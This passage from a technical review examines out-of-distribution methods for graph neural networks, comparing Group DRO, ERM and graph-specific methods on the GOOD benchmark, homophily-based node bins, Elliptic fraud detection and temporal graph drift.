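DrugOOD, another benchmark from 2022, concentrates on molecules. It draws its data from ChEMBL, a large collection of laboratory tests, and includes a pipeline for making further datasets. Gui and colleagues point out that it covers only covariate shift and doesn't test any method designed for graphs. In GDS, an earlier collection of eight datasets, they count only the coloured digits as concept shift. In GOOD, Group DRO and ERM differed by more than the noise only under concept shift. A benchmark without concept shift could therefore miss the cases where the choice between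 the two methods matters most.

### Methods designed for graphs

EERM, which trains on edited copies of the graph, had the highest accuracy on web pages from new universities, at 24.61 ± 4.86 per cent. It classified about 13 more pages correctly than ERM did, but its accuracy was not far above guessing. With concept shift on the same web pages, EERM and ERM both scored 27.83 per cent.

EERM ran out of memory on all four versions of the arXiv network. On the other ten node-level versions, it did better than ERM on three, all under covariate shift, worse on six and tied on one. It did worst on the artificial graph, where it scored 52.9 per cent under covariate shift and ERM scored 76.0. Gui and colleagues conclude that learning to generate environments is possible, but that this kind of adversarial training is difficult and needs more work.

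The largest gain over ERM on molecules came from DIR, which looks for the part of each graph that determines the label and combines it with parts of other graphs. For molecule size under concept shift, DIR scored 72.61, compared with 63.26 for ERM and 61.37 for Group DRO. Under covariate shift it scored 57.11, which is below ERM. Gui and colleagues explain that DIR recombines existing parts but doesn't create new kinds of graph. Min-max training has a similar limit, because it can only change the proportions of the training environments.

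Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, was best in 6 of the 14 node-level versions. On the smaller citation network, with environments defined by each node's number of links, it reached 63.65 per cent under concept shift, about three points more than ERM or Group DRO. Mixup uses a modified neural network, so part of this gain may come from the architecture. When publication year defined the environments, it scored 2.5 points below ERM under concept shift.

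### Nodes with unusual neighbours

GOOD divides nodes by recorded variables such as language. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, instead divided them by local homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node. They sorted the nodes of each graph into up to four bins, from 0–25 per cent to 75–100 per cent, and asked whether models fail on nodes with unusual local homophily.

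In PubMed and arXiv, two citation networks, most papers are linked mainly to papers of their own class. The exceptions are in the lowest bin, which contains 14 per cent of the nodes in PubMed and 18 per cent in arXiv. Ness and colleagues first trained each model with ERM, then retrained either its last layer or the whole model with Group DRO, using the bins as groups.

The table gives macro-F1 scores for two GNNs and an ordinary neural network that ignores links. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes and ranges from 0 to 1. The gap is the score on the whole test set minus the score in the lowest bin.

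| Dataset and model | Gap with ERM | Gain in lowest bin, last layer retrained | Gain in lowest bin, whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, GCN | 0.364 | 0.025 | 0.122 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.353 | 0.116 | 0.162 |
| PubMed, no links | 0.208 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| arXiv, GCN | 0.332 | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| arXiv, GraphSAGE | 0.356 | 0.053 | 0.128 |
| arXiv, no links | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.023 |

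For the two GNNs, retraining the whole model raised the score in the lowest bin by 28 to 46 per cent of the original gap. These gains are far clearer than any in GOOD, but they often came with lower scores on other nodes. Ness and colleagues also chose the Group DRO models by their validation score in the unusual bin and the ERM models by their overall accuracy, so part of the gain may come from this difference in selection.

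The network without links had the highest score in the lowest bin on both datasets when trained with ERM. When most neighbours belong to other classes, averaging their features can mislead a GNN more than it helps. However, the earlier layers often still contain the useful information, since retraining only the last layer recovered over 70 per cent of the full gain in 8 of the 17 combinations of model and dataset where the comparison was statistically meaningful.

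The results also show that a rare group is not necessarily the worst one. In the Amazon-ratings dataset, most nodes have neighbours of other classes, and the rare nodes are those in the highest bin. GCN's macro-F1 for these nodes was 0.408 above its score for the whole test set. Retraining with Group DRO lowered this score by 0.150, as expected, because the method gives more weight to bins with a high loss, whether or not they are rare.

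This study tests min-max training only on known groups, because every test bin was also a training bin. The result would also hold on a new network if each bin contained the same kinds of nodes and only the bins' proportions changed. That could happen if, for example, students in a social network befriended more people who aren't students. Ness and colleagues did not test such a network. Their bins also use the true labels of all neighbours, including neighbours in the test set. A team without those labels would have to estimate them before assigning nodes to bins, and errors in the estimates would put some nodes in the wrong bin.

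### A falling share of fraud

Sometimes the label proportions change most between training and testing. In Elliptic, the series of Bitcoin transaction snapshots, 11.6 per cent of the labelled transactions in the training period were criminal. In the worst test snapshot this fell to 0.3 per cent, or three transactions out of 960. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) tested how well fraud detectors perform under this change.

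The data have 49 snapshots, each covering about two weeks, with no links between them. Maganti trained on the first 34 and tested on the rest, keeping the transactions and links of the test period out of the training graph. A random forest that used only the 165 recorded features of each transaction scored an F1 of 0.821 for fraud. GraphSAGE, the best GNN, scored 0.689, and an ordinary neural network scored 0.549. After the 42nd snapshot, when the share of fraud dropped, all three nearly stopped working.

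The random forest has some graph information, because 71 of its features summarise neighbouring transactions. The test gave the neural networks an advantage, because Maganti used their F1 scores in the test period to decide when to stop training them. The random forest's lead is therefore probably not due to an unfair test.

Whether the model could see the test period during training mattered more than the choice of GNN. GraphSAGE reached an F1 score of 0.689 with the real links in the main comparison, but only 0.294 when it could see the test period's features and links during training. Maganti also reports that replacing the real links with random ones raised GraphSAGE's score from 0.290 to 0.380, and concludes that the real links are harmful. But 0.290 is far below 0.689, so this experiment doesn't show that links harm a well-trained model.

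Part of the collapse occurs because the F1 score depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a detector catches 67 per cent of all fraud and wrongly flags 1.9 per cent of legitimate transactions, which roughly matches GraphSAGE's average results. If 11.6 per cent of transactions are fraudulent, its F1 score is 0.74. If only 0.3 per cent are fraudulent, its F1 score is 0.17, because false alarms far outnumber the fraud it catches.

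Maganti's main comparison doesn't include min-max training, but the mixture theorem implies that such training could guard against changes in the share of fraud. If the environments are snapshots, their mixtures cover only the range of fraud shares in the training period. If the environments are fraudulent and legitimate transactions, their mixtures cover every share from 0 to 100 per cent, and the guarantee applies to the error rate as long as only the shares of the two groups change.

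A min-max guarantee on the error rate isn't enough for a fraud detector. Suppose training brings the error rate down to 10 per cent for both fraudulent and legitimate transactions. Among 1,000 transactions with three frauds, the detector catches 2.7 frauds on average and raises about 100 false alarms. The overall error rate is 10 per cent, as guaranteed, but the F1 score is only 0.05. Raising the alarm threshold would address this more directly than changing the group weights. However, setting the threshold requires an estimate of the new share of fraud, and three cases are too few for a reliable one.

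### A better fit to one period and a worse fit to the next

In the third study, *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which nodes and links will appear next in small parts of a changing network. During training, one model's loss on data from the training period fell by a factor of 7.8, while its loss on data from the following period rose by a factor of 3.4. After about 500 training steps, each time the training-period loss halved, the later-period loss grew by a factor of about 1.5.

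The cause is growing confidence that certain links won't occur. For each possible link, let $p$ be its probability in the training period and $q$ its probability in the next one. As the model moves from a neutral prediction of ½ towards $p$, the rate at which its loss in the next period changes at the end of this path is

$$\frac{(q-p)\left(\tfrac12-p\right)}{p(1-p)}.$$

A positive value means that fitting the training period more closely worsens performance in the next period. This happens when a link is rare in training and becomes more common later, and the value grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

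One link in the data had a probability of 0.0014 in the training period and 0.185 in the next period. If the model predicts 0.05, its average log loss on this link is 0.055 in the first period and 0.60 in the second. If it fits the training data perfectly and predicts 0.0014, the losses are 0.011 and 1.22. The closer fit lowers the loss by 0.045 in the first period but raises it by 0.62 in the second.

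The evidence for the exact relation between the two losses comes mainly from one type of model. In a second type, the loss in the training period fell from 187 to 145, while the loss in the next period fell only slightly, from 313 to 302. Li and colleagues ran this check only once, and it failed the success criterion they had set beforehand. They suggest that this model's confidence grew much less during training.

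Correcting the model as new snapshots arrived helped little. Knowing the true current frequency of every link would have removed 60 per cent of the error in these frequencies. The best correction based on past snapshots achieved only 5.7 per cent of that improvement, because the frequencies changed too much from one snapshot to the next. Retraining all the model's parameters on recent data worked less well than adjusting the predicted frequencies. Adapting a model after deployment is therefore not a safe substitute for robust training when a network changes this quickly.

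Li and colleagues didn't test min-max training. With time windows as environments, it could help only if the link was common in at least one window. Suppose the link's probability is 0.0014 in one window and 0.185 in another of equal length. ERM would predict 0.093. Min-max training on the raw loss would predict 0.185, because the second window has the higher loss for any prediction below one half. If the next period resembles the second window, the loss is 0.52 with ERM and 0.48 with min-max training, compared with 1.22 for a model trained only on windows like the first. In this example, almost all the reduction in loss comes from having the second window in the training data.

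### Why the gains are small

In GOOD's concept versions, the training environments are deliberately similar. In the artificial graphs, each motif appears with its usual base shape in 99, 97 and 95 per cent of cases in the three training environments, and the link between motif and base shape disappears in the test. Exceptions make up 3 per cent of cases when ERM weights the environments equally. They would make up only 5 per cent even if Group DRO put all its weight on the third environment. Group DRO's accuracy was 81.43 per cent and ERM's was 81.44.

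If these graphs were grouped by both base shape and motif, training could give the exceptions much more weight. The result is therefore evidence against using these particular environments as groups, and weaker evidence about how min-max training would perform with better groups.

Under covariate shift, where the test environments lie outside the training mixtures, Group DRO barely improved on ERM. When the test graphs were larger than any in training, ERM's accuracy on the motifs fell from 92.3 to 51.7 per cent, and Group DRO reached 52.0. With new colours, ERM's accuracy on the digits fell from 78.0 to 28.6 per cent, and Group DRO reached 29.1. Group DRO reweights the training graphs, and no weighting of them can produce a new colour or a larger size. Similar environments can't explain these small gains, and there was room for larger ones, since ERM lost more than 40 points in both tests.

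Changes in label proportions are less likely to explain the results on GOOD as a whole. Gui and colleagues chose environment variables that should not affect the label, so label proportions should be fairly stable in the covariate versions. But in the fraud data, the change in label proportions is the most obvious difference between the training and test periods.

How researchers choose the final model affects results more than whether they train it with Group DRO or ERM. Gui and colleagues report results using validation data from the training environments and using validation data with its own shift. The table shows three tests with concept shift.

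| Environments | ERM, familiar validation data | Group DRO, familiar validation data | ERM, shifted validation data | Group DRO, shifted validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, HIV | 65.31 | 65.89 | 72.33 | 73.64 |
| Molecule size, HIV | 44.75 | 45.42 | 63.26 | 61.37 |
| User language, Twitch | 48.57 | 47.44 | 57.32 | 60.27 |

Using shifted validation data improved ERM by 7 to 18.5 points. On Twitch, Group DRO led by 3 points with shifted validation data but trailed by 1.1 points with familiar validation data, so the largest of its clear gains depended on the validation set. In the study of temporal graphs, the model that best fitted the training period performed worst in the next period, which suggests why familiar data can be misleading.

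Shifted validation data aren't always available. In GOOD's coloured digits, colour predicts the label strongly in training, weakly in validation and not at all in the test. A team that has labelled data in which the shortcut is weaker, as in this validation set, could also use some of them as an additional training environment. Mixtures of the training environments would then cover a wider range of correlations, and Group DRO could give weight to more examples that go against the shortcut.

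Gui and colleagues also didn't use the strong penalties on large parameters that Group DRO needed on images. They set this penalty to zero and tuned only the step size of the group weights, trying three to eight values. In one ERM run on the HIV data, the AUC was 0.994 on the training molecules and 0.826 on new molecules from the same scaffold environments. This leaves little training loss for the group weights to reweight. Selecting the model on shifted validation data partly corrects this by stopping earlier, when the training AUC was 0.916.

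Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, though. On the solubility data, the same kind of network had an average error of 0.118 in training and 0.122 on new molecules with familiar scaffolds, so it hardly overfitted. On new scaffolds, the error was 0.200 with ERM and 0.193 with Group DRO, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.
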